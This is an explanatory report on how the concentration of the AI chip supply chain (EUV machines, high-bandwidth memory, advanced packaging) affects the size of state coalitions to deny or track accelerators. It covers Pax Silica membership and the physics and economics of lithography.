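# How long semiconductor chokepoints will keep AI coalition membership small

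## What is a semiconductor chokepoint, and why would it keep an AI coalition small?

A semiconductor chokepoint is an input to computer chips that few suppliers make and that buyers cannot replace within a few years. Chokepoints matter most for AI accelerators, the chip packages that developers use to train and run large AI models. Training one of the most capable ("frontier") models takes tens of thousands of accelerators. Nearly all accelerators come from a few factories, most of them in East Asia, and those factories depend on a few toolmakers in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Because accelerators are expensive and few companies make them, governments that wanted to restrain or monitor AI development would probably find them easier to control than software, which is easy to copy, or researchers, who can move abroad.

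A coalition here is a group of states that act together to control, track or limit the supply of AI computing power. Agreements on global problems usually need wide membership because a few holdouts can undo everyone else's work, but an agreement about chips might need fewer members. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that when AI computing power is concentrated in a few places, for instance because of export controls, fewer governments have to take part for verification to succeed. The number needed depends on what each country supplies.

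### The route of one accelerator

Nvidia, an American company, designs data-centre accelerators but owns no factory that could make them. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists its suppliers: TSMC and Samsung for silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung for memory, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly and testing. The company describes this supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia.

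Making the processor starts with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest layers need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. ASML in turn depends on other firms, such as the German optics company ZEISS, with which it developed the machine's mirrors, each with more than 100 layers. A chip factory, or fab, also needs machines that deposit, etch and inspect material, which come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, treats these toolmakers as complements, so a fab that lacks one kind of machine cannot make up for it with more of another.

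TSMC of Taiwan then fabricates the processor, or logic die. It is a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the logic in AI chips. They also say that most AI chips were made with versions of a single process generation, five-nanometre, which probably only two or three plants supported.

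A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so each accelerator also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked in layers right beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of it.

A separate manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins the logic die to the memory stacks, and TSMC dominates this step too. In its CoWoS process, the die and the stacks sit side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data project by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

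A chokepoint lasts until somebody else can supply the product, whereas a shortage ends when existing suppliers build more. The same data illustrate the difference. Packaging held back accelerator output in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded and memory became the scarce input. The expansion eased the shortage but did not weaken TSMC's position in packaging.

### Measuring concentration

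Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares, which economists usually scale so that a monopoly scores 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s₁ is the first firm's share of the market, s₂ the second's, and so on. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so a score of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal firms. In the paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York, calculated or collected the index for each layer of the AI supply chain.

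| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

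US competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Model developers, the companies that attract the most public attention, work in the least concentrated market in the table.

Coalitions consist of states, so these figures for firms need to be regrouped by country. In memory, a top share of 57% and an index of 4,174 imply that the other two firms hold a little over 20% each. Two of the three firms, including the leader, SK Hynix, are South Korean. South Korea therefore has almost four-fifths of the market, and the country-level index is about 6,600, equivalent to about one and a half states with equal shares. The gap between the two measures is much wider for developers of frontier models. Akimitsu found that their index stays near 500 when each developer counts separately and passes 5,000 when they are grouped by country,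 since almost all of them are American or Chinese.

The correction can also go the other way. ASML is one firm with a perfect score, yet its machine contains German optics, so Germany could hold up a delivery too. This gives a coalition a second place to intervene, but outsiders still have only one supplier.

Nor does the index measure how long a replacement would take, which is half of what makes an input a chokepoint. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers use in small amounts, scores 9,804 because China produces about 99% of it. On the index it looks almost as secure a monopoly as EUV lithography. But Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing streams of aluminium and zinc ore could yield five times current production if refiners added the equipment to recover it. No comparable shortcut exists for an EUV machine. (China did restrict gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States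 in 2024, so a coalition without China would have a vulnerability of its own until somebody added that equipment.)

Akimitsu also argues that the main danger of a chokepoint is losing access to the input, rather than having to pay more for it. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ%. For gallium in a chip, θ is close to zero. The argument fits memory less well, because Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of component costs for the leading US-designed accelerators at the end of 2025. Akimitsu's emphasis on access still seems right when a coalition denies an input to outsiders. A buyer can outbid rivals for a scarce input, but can't get it at any price if every possible seller belongs to the coalition.

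### How many states a coalition needs

An accelerator requires all of its indispensable inputs at once. A coalition that wants to deny accelerators to outsiders therefore needs to cut off only one of them. To do that it must recruit every state able to supply the chosen input, because a single supplier left outside could sell to everyone else. The easiest choice is the input with the fewest supplier states. If nᵢ(t) is the number of states able to supply input i at the needed scale in year t, the smallest possible coalition has

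m(t) = min over inputs i of nᵢ(t)

members. Suppose that accelerators need just three inputs. The Netherlands supplies EUV machines. South Korea and the United States supply HBM. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States can fabricate advanced logic, through TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Now let an outsider, X, build up an industry of its own one step at a time.

| What X can make | States supplying EUV | States supplying HBM | States supplying logic | m(t) | Smallest coalition without X |
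|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Netherlands |
| EUV machines | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | South Korea, United States |
| EUV machines and HBM | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | None |

The number m(t) rises from one to two and stays there even after X can make everything, but the members change. In the last row, the only pair that works is the Netherlands and X itself. X has become a necessary member, meaning a state whose refusal to take part would leave outsiders a complete route to the chips. A forecast that gave only the coalition's size would leave this out, though for most governments it would be the most important fact about the coalition.

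The example also shows that a coalition can lose one chokepoint without much consequence. If X masters lithography, the coalition can still withhold memory chips. It keeps its leverage until X obtains the last input it needs.

Real coalitions are larger than m(t), partly because the formula assumes a single recipe. If X can print adequate circuits with an older kind of lithography machine, X no longer needs EUV, and the coalition has to block the older route as well. The coalition's members also presumably want accelerators for themselves. The Netherlands alone could refuse to sell machines to the whole world, but that would not get it any chips. In the example, the smallest coalition that could both deny chips to others and make its own is the Netherlands with either South Korea or the United States, though neither partner could soon match TSMC's volume.

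The last complication is that an embargo on new tools doesn't disable the ones customers already have. EUV machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would keep printing wafers after a Dutch embargo. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement accounts for this. It presumes approval for chip sales between members but requires a unanimous vote of its governing council before anyone transfers chipmaking equipment, because accelerators usually last a few years while the equipment can make new ones for many years. Toolmakers keep some control over installed machines because, as Marciniak points out, a fab also needs spare parts and service engineers. Withdrawing those would gradually reduce output. In the short run, then, a state with enough installed machines counts as a supplier of advanced logic, whether or not it could ever build such a machine. A tool embargo mostly limits how far an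 outsider can grow, while a memory embargo stops its accelerator production as soon as its memory stocks run out.

### Why tracking takes more members than denial

Some proposals aim to track every chip, rather than deny chips to anyone, so that inspectors can check what its owner uses it for. Tracking needs more members than denial, which only has to block one step in the supply chain. A tracking coalition has to follow chips through every step, because a die that leaves a monitored fab could go to an unmonitored packaging plant. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the fabrication of memory and logic, then testing, packaging and assembly, until each accelerator is in a declared data centre. They also suggest monitoring key inputs such as EUV machines. In the three-input example, with X making nothing, denial takes one state, while tracking takes all four supplier states plus those that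 assemble servers or host data centres.

Concentrated supply still helps monitors a great deal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometres as of 2023. Some production steps would also be easier to monitor than others. Epoch AI estimates that four American chip designers consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the remaining logic dies go into phones, personal computers and similar products. A control on memory or packaging would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a control on logic would affect much of the electronics industry.

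A concentrated supply chain does not help a coalition control chips that have already left the factory. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think that controls on today's supply chain would be enough to keep newly made accelerators inside a monitored system, with a halt to production as the last resort. They worry more about existing chips. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but had identified the facilities housing only 15%. Its search covered only large sites, so a determined government would do better. Even so, a coalition formed around the chip suppliers tomorrow would face a large stock of uncounted chips, some of them in non-member states.

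### Three ways a chokepoint can end

People who ask when a chokepoint will end may mean when an outsider can make some AI chips, when it can make enough to train a dangerous or frontier system, or when it can match the leading suppliers in both quality and volume. These events could be years apart, and each would undermine a different plan.

Once a country outside the coalition makes even some of its own AI chips, the coalition can no longer track every new chip. This has already happened with China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an emerging Chinese supply chain produces "some notable AI chips", though they still consider it feasible to monitor existing production.

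How many chips are enough depends on what the coalition wants to prevent. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors. Scher and colleagues propose a much lower threshold, banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a little below the scale of several well-known models of 2025. On their figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would reach that limit in two years, so 1,000 would reach it in about twelve days. A country that could make only a few thousand such chips a year could therefore exceed the lower limit without threatening a coalition concerned only with frontier models. The number of chips needed also falls over time, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power that a given capability requires.

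nᵢ(t) counts only states that can supply the input "at the needed scale." When a smaller amount is enough to worry the coalition, more states count as suppliers and the coalition has to be larger.

Parity matters because it would remove one incentive to join the coalition. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects states to join a chip agreement partly to keep their access to the best accelerators. That incentive lasts as long as outsiders' accelerators are clearly worse or much scarcer. Once an outsider can export equally good accelerators in volume, other states can get them without accepting the coalition's rules.

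### An asset that may not last

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. The chip supply chain is a large part of his answer. A few fabs make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a few firms supply the memory and equipment, so governments can realistically monitor and control new production. He expects this to be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. He thinks the spread of production would be difficult to reverse, and that more states with AI industries would mean more governments to satisfy in any negotiation. He therefore calls the supply chain's concentration a "governance asset" and wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it. At a minimum, he argues, such equipment should go only to jurisdictions likely to comply with future verification.

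This is an argument that concentration makes restraint feasible, but it does not show that concentration is enough. Barnett's plan also requires limits on training, monitored data centres, international inspection and restrictions on some research. He lists algorithmic progress among developments that are almost impossible to undo.

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, accepts the premise but worries that it won't hold for long. He reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, from customer checks at cloud companies to off-switches inside chips, and concluded that all of them rest on what he calls the "concentration dependency". China is investing heavily to end its reliance on foreign chips, and he writes that a system of controls that ignores this is "building on a foundation it cannot control". Belfield is less worried. Each of the sensitive goods under the Nuclear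 Suppliers Group, the club of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, he notes, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. The industry took decades and trillions of dollars to become this concentrated, and he thinks that is unlikely to change in the foreseeable future.

Belfield and Ansari may disagree less than they appear to. Belfield writes about state-of-the-art chips, and his case is strongest against the claim that outsiders will reach parity. Ansari is concerned with leverage, which could disappear well before parity if an outsider made enough chips for its own purposes. Neither gives a date for the loss of concentration.

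Ansari gives a rough idea of how long it would have to last. He estimates that the mechanisms a treaty would most need, such as tamper-resistant meters inside the chips, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread through the world's stock of accelerators. Counting from his paper's publication in April 2026, they would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Scher and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They allow two to five years for development but think engineers could retrofit existing chips in another one or two, provided governments were already tracking those chips. A coalition willing to rely on human inspectors and locked-down data centres would not have to wait for these mechanisms, but its members would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive sites.

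## Have coalitions built around chip suppliers stayed small so far?

Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly tried to organise the states that supply the chip industry, and the number taking part has depended on what it asked of them. When it wanted other governments to withhold chipmaking tools from China, it needed one partner and later two. Pax Silica, an American initiative that requires much less of its members, grew from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months.

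### The tool controls of 2019 and 2023

In the first case, the Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, as Gore-Langton (2026) notes in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. The US government had pressed for this, but no third government had to agree because ASML was the only company that made such machines.

Restricting older tools required more partners. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI accelerators and equipment for making advanced chips. American firms dominated several kinds of equipment but made no competitive lithography machines. ASML and Japan's Nikon both sold immersion DUV machines, which print fine features using deep ultraviolet light and a film of water between lens and wafer. Tokyo Electron could also replace some American etching and deposition tools. If the United States had acted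 alone, its controls would have cost American firms sales without necessarily stopping Chinese fabs.

In January 2023 the American, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding on exports of chipmaking equipment. They published no joint text, and each changed its own export rules. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September for its more advanced immersion lithography machines. Neither country named China as the target.

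The membership is close to what a count of suppliers would predict, since these three states were home to nearly all the firms that could sell the tools in question. Germany could stay out because ZEISS's optics reach chip factories inside ASML's machines, so a Dutch licence covers them too. Even with so few members, the group took seven months to get from the understanding to the Dutch rules, and Chinese chipmakers imported machines in the meantime.

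### Chip 4

A small group of important suppliers can also achieve very little. In 2022 the United States proposed a group with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which the press called Chip 4. Its members designed and made nearly all the world's accelerators and most of the memory those chips use. South Korea hesitated because China was the largest market for its chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix ran large memory plants there. Officials met by video in February 2023 and discussed early warning of supply disruptions, but the group never produced joint export controls.

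Chip 4 had one more member than the 2023 alignment and arguably more leverage, since its members were home to both TSMC and the leading memory makers. Size does not explain their different results. The 2023 talks covered a specific list of machines that the three governments could license, whereas Chip 4 had no agreed purpose, and South Korea could see more clearly what it might lose in China than what it would gain.

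### Pax Silica's growth

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres. Pax Silica grew from seven founding signatories to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. The names of most signatories that joined in between come from news reports.

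| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| By March 2026 | India | 10 |
| By the end of May 2026 | Philippines, Finland, Greece, Norway, Sweden | about 15 |
| June to August 2026 | Netherlands, Germany, European Union, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama, Italy | 25 |

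The names add up to 24, one short of ITIF's total, and the reports differ slightly. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine parties joining in the last week of June, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten. Howell (2026) and *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage*, a hostile opinion piece from May, list Greece as a member, but other accounts include it among the June arrivals. The European Union is a signatory alongside several of its own member states, so the 25 signatories include fewer than 25 countries. A figure of 27 for November 2026 is less certain than ITIF's August count.

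Joining Pax Silica commits signatories to little. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that relays a Euronews report. The Commission's own notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026), mentions stronger supply chains, better coordination among partners and opportunities for European business. None of this obliges signatories to withhold chips or chipmaking machines from anyone.

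Pax Silica's signatories have not agreed to restrain AI either. ITIF counts 35 countries that back a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which is about wider access to AI and faster deployment. According to MLex, what seems to be the same text commits them to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". Turning Pax Silica into a coalition for limiting AI development would mean asking many of its members to reverse a position they had just taken.

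### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States tried to deepen Pax Silica on 15 November 2026, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at what the State Department called a founders' retreat. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026), the signatories were the initiative's seven founders plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. These were also the first ten governments to join, so the list probably reflects the order of joining more than importance to the chip industry.

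The ten proposed five working groups:

- innovation policy
- adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

Export controls would most likely fall under the last of these, and the declaration does cover unauthorised technology transfers. But its scope is very broad. "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials and know-how, as well as the parts and raw materials needed to produce them, and "critical infrastructure" includes ports, power and communications. These details come from *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) that draws on the *Financial Times*. The report adds that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding system of joint export limits on China. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, told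 the *Financial Times* that chip design technology, chipmaking equipment and the ports that ship the products may all be in different countries. In his view, the declaration matters because the participants now treat their security as a shared responsibility.

The Netherlands had signed the original Pax Silica Declaration in June but was not among the ten. The *Financial Times* expected it to sign the new text within days, together with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. On 25 November, a commentary in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), still referred to the United States and nine others, which suggests that the Europeans had not yet signed. European Union countries objected to vague definitions, the wording on superintelligence and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according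 to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

Taiwan's absence is more striking, given TSMC's dominance in AI chips. According to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, Taiwan attended the December 2025 launch as a guest, alongside Canada, the European Union and the OECD. It is not among the seven founders, on Howell's list from May or among the states Helberg named in June. The obstacle is probably diplomatic. None of the countries in the table has formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and several would risk a serious dispute with China by signing a declaration alongside Taiwan.

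### Why states joined

Membership more than tripled while accelerators continued to be made in the same places. Of the later members, only the Netherlands and Germany supply anything indispensable to EUV lithography, and the rest had other things to offer or gain.

Chile and Argentina mine copper and lithium, and Kazakhstan has uranium and industrial metals. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and large state investment funds. The State Department has said it intends to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund and hopes that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add to it. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. Jewish Insider reported that the June summit in Washington also brought together AI companies, investors and officials from at least two dozen countries looking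 for deals.

Panama is included because of shipping. The State Department wants to start a cargo-checking system there called the Silicon Highway, with cryptographic records of shipments and AI-assisted risk assessments. It has offered up to $50 million for the system, but the public funding notice listed the programme's estimated total as $0, and Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a recipient by mid-November. Panama contributes nothing to denying anyone an EUV machine, but it could be quite useful to a coalition that wanted to track chips, because smugglers and honest exporters use the same ports.

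Some governments joined partly to influence American policy. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed in Washington on 23 June, on a trip made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, an American bill that would press allies into tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch cabinet hoped looking like a reliable partner would persuade Congress that existing restrictions were enough. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, gave a similar reason for including partners in decisions about technology controls. He wanted shared standards "rather than having something that gets imposed", as quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

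The State Department drafted a letter telling governments that they could not belong to both an American AI coalition and a rival Chinese one, according to a Reuters report relayed by Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* (2026). If the department enforces that rule, the US would have a reason to recruit even states with no chip industry, to keep them out of China's coalition. But membership has also drawn domestic opposition. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

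### Needed members and invited members

A coalition may invite states it doesn't need, for any of the reasons above. Pax Silica's total of 25 mostly reflects such invitations, so it is very weak evidence of how many governments would have to cooperate to keep accelerators from an outsider. The 2023 alignment is better evidence, even though it covered only tools.

Necessary members matter most for denial, while invited members can also help with supply security, which means ensuring members' own access to an input. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from a Berlin think tank, accordingly treats Pax Silica as a supply-chain resilience initiative and lists the "somewhat erratic" American export controls separately. Each additional supplier state makes supply more secure but denial harder, because it is one more government to persuade. Nearly all gallium comes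 from China, for example, so Pax Silica's members would be safer if three or four of them refined it too.

The two aims could conflict over time. If Pax Silica helps a member that now makes no advanced chips to build a factory for them, the alliance becomes less exposed to an earthquake or a blockade around Taiwan. But if that member later left, it might be able to supply outsiders, so a denial coalition would have to keep it from leaving. Most signatories are still a long way from having such a factory, and the danger is smaller if the factory still depends on imported tools and foreign service engineers.

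### The case that a small core still decides

Some observers think that a much smaller group among Pax Silica's many signatories holds the real power. Carnegie Endowment (2026), in its analysis of India's entry, mentions commentators who see the initiative as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. It adds that the State Department has always presented Pax Silica as more about AI than semiconductors.

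This reading fits the evidence on tools well. The MATCH Act targets the Netherlands and Japan, the same two partners as in 2023, and Washington has not asked Chile or Greece to restrict exports of lithography machines. But judged by who supplies EUV machines, advanced logic, memory and the other main chipmaking tools, the small core has five members: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It is not the same group as the ten governments that signed in San Francisco.

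| Supplier | 2023 tool controls | Chip 4 | Pax Silica Declaration | First ten in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | No | Since June 2026 | No |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | Yes | Guest at launch | No |

None of these groups has included all five. A denial coalition may not need them all, but one meant to track accelerators from wafer to data centre would. It would need a form of agreement that Taiwan could join and other governments would sign.

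A small core also gives each member a strong bargaining position. On 26 November 2026 Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the government opposed the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders and was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop it. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), another *Global Times* article, cites Reuters as reporting that if the bill passes, the Netherlands will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the rest of the European Union. The machines at issue account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, so the Dutch are unlikely to drop their objection.

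The United States can sometimes restrict chip supplies without the consent of the supplier's government. In 2020 it extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei even though Taiwan's government had not joined a coalition. ASML is exposed to similar pressure because it makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

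## When could China print advanced chips without ASML?

China already prints 7 nm-class chips, but on ASML's machines. SMIC, its largest foundry, exposes the finest layers several times on imported immersion DUV machines. Without ASML, China would need its own immersion or EUV machines. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. In 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began building immersion machines in very small numbers. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype EUV machine that generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip when journalists last reported on it.

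### Reaching 7 nm with immersion DUV

Rayleigh's equation gives the smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the feature, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics bring to the wafer. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) gives immersion machines a wavelength of 193 nm and an aperture of 1.35, which puts their theoretical limit at about 36 nm. ASML says that light of this wavelength can print features down to 38 nm in practice. According to ASML, an aperture above 1 is impossible without the water between lens and wafer. A standard EUV machine has a much smaller aperture, 0.33, but it prints 13 nm features because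 its wavelength is only 13.5 nm.

At best, one immersion exposure can print lines 38 nm wide with equal gaps between them, so the pattern repeats every 76 nm. Despite its name, a 7 nm process has no 7 nm lines. The tightest metal wires repeat about every 40 nm in TSMC's 7 nm process and about every 30 nm in its 5 nm process. Both are too fine for a single exposure, but interleaving two patterns can in principle reduce the repeat distance to 38 nm, and interleaving four can reduce it to 19 nm.

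Fabs have two main ways to interleave patterns. They can split the design between two masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern, and print and etch each in turn. Or they can print one set of temporary lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and then remove the lines, leaving two walls of film in place of each line. Repeating the process gives four walls per original line. The thickness of the film sets the spacing, so alignment matters less, but the walls run across the whole pattern, and the fab needs more exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a break.

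Every exposure has to line up with the ones before it. Engineers call the misalignment "overlay", and ASML's best immersion machines keep it to 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. An error that size narrows a 20 nm gap between lines by an eighth and a 15 nm gap by a sixth. An older or less accurate machine could close some gaps entirely and short the circuit.

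The repetition also takes up machine time. ASML's best immersion scanners expose 330 wafers an hour, but only about 82 an hour at a layer that needs four exposures. Even so, most of the extra cost of multipatterning probably comes not from the scanner but from the deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection that go with each pass, and from the chips those steps ruin. Es'kin and colleagues price an immersion scanner at about €50 million, so each wafer per hour of capacity at that layer requires about €600,000 of scanner, compared with over $1.1 million for a $250 million EUV machine that exposes 220 wafers an hour.

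Small losses compound quickly. If, for illustration, each extra pass spoiled 0.5% of the chips, thirty extra passes would leave 0.995³⁰, or 86%, of the chips that would otherwise have worked. At 1% per pass, 74% would remain.

A South Korean industry official quoted in The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* argues that if a fab needs several exposures (multipatterning) to match one EUV exposure, "the economics simply don't work". That is a strong objection for a company that has to sell its chips at a profit, but a weaker one for a government that wants AI chips whatever they cost. Still, The Star reports that multipatterning is straining the finances of SMIC and China's main memory makers. Ahn Ki-hyun of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association considers EUV "effectively indispensable" below 7 nm.

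### How an EUV machine works

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine keeps the light in a near-vacuum and steers it with mirrors instead of lenses.

ASML's machines make EUV light from tin. A generator shoots out molten droplets about 25 microns across at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a stronger one turns the pancake into a plasma that emits the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. A curved collector mirror gathers the light and sends it to a point at the scanner's entrance called the intermediate focus, where ASML measures the power of its sources. Tin debris would soon dirty the collector, so hydrogen flows through the chamber. *EUV Source for Lithography* (Fomenkov, 2018) explains that the hydrogen slows the debris and reacts with tin to form a gas that pumps can remove.

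Four mirrors, together called the illuminator, then shape the beam and direct it onto the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with the circuit drawn on it in material that absorbs the light. Six more mirrors shrink the reflected image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer, which is coated with a light-sensitive resist. *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) gives these mirror counts and reports that each mirror absorbs more than 30% of the light. Most EUV mirrors consist of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects only a little light, but SPIE, the optics society, explains that the right spacing makes the reflections reinforce one another. The surfaces have to be smooth to within tens of picometres, less than the width of an atom.

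The mask and the wafer each sit on a stage. Both stages move during an exposure, and the mask travels four times as fast because its pattern is four times as large. The wafer stage then steps to the next field, usually the area of one or a few chips, and the machine repeats the scan until it has covered the wafer.

### Source power and wafers per hour

A wafer 300 mm across has an area of 707 cm². If the resist needs a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre, exposing the whole wafer takes about 14 joules. Ten mirrors and a mask make eleven reflections. At 70% each, they pass 0.7¹¹, or about 2%, of the light. If P is the source's power in watts, the ideal limit is

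wafers per hour = 3,600 × P × 0.7¹¹ / 14.1

The last column below is based instead on Fomenkov's report that an ASML machine with a 246-watt source exposed 140 wafers an hour at this dose. The calculation assumes that output rises in proportion to power.

| Source power | Power at the wafer, ideal | Exposure time, ideal | Wafers per hour, ideal | Wafers per hour, scaled from ASML's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
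| 15 W | 0.3 W | 48 seconds | 75 | 9 |
| 100 W | 2.0 W | 7 seconds | 500 | 57 |
| 600 W | 11.9 W | 1.2 seconds | 3,000 | 341 |

The ideal figures are far too high, mainly because the eleven reflections are not the only source of light loss. *EUV Source Requirements for EUV Lithography*, by Ota, Watanabe and colleagues, includes a throughput model from the mid-2000s that starts with 115 watts at the intermediate focus and ends with 0.32 watts at the wafer, about 0.3% instead of the ideal 2%. The model's illuminator passes 8.4% of the light, whereas four plain mirrors that each reflect 70% would pass 24%. The model also subtracts losses from gas, polarisation, wavelengths that the mirrors reflect badly, and ageing components.

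The ideal example also leaves out the time a machine spends moving and aligning wafers, which takes 27 of the 36 seconds per wafer in Ota and colleagues' model. It omits the pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask but absorbs some light. Fomenkov reported 116 wafers an hour with a pellicle, down from 140 without one. Machines also stop for maintenance.

Scaling from the real machine includes most of these losses, but it overestimates throughput for strong sources because brighter light doesn't speed up wafer handling. ASML's newest machines expose about 220 wafers an hour with 600-watt sources, according to TechSpot, while scaling predicts 341. Scaling underestimates throughput for weak sources, so a 100-watt machine might expose somewhat more than the predicted 57 wafers an hour.

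On these figures, a 15-watt source could expose test wafers but could not support a factory. About four machines with 100-watt sources would match the output of one of ASML's. This would make little commercial sense, but a government could pay for it if the machines were reliable and had optics as good as ASML's.

The optics affect output as well as image sharpness. If each surface reflected 65% instead of 70%, the eleven together would pass less than half as much light, and the source would need more than twice the power to compensate.

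### China's own immersion machines

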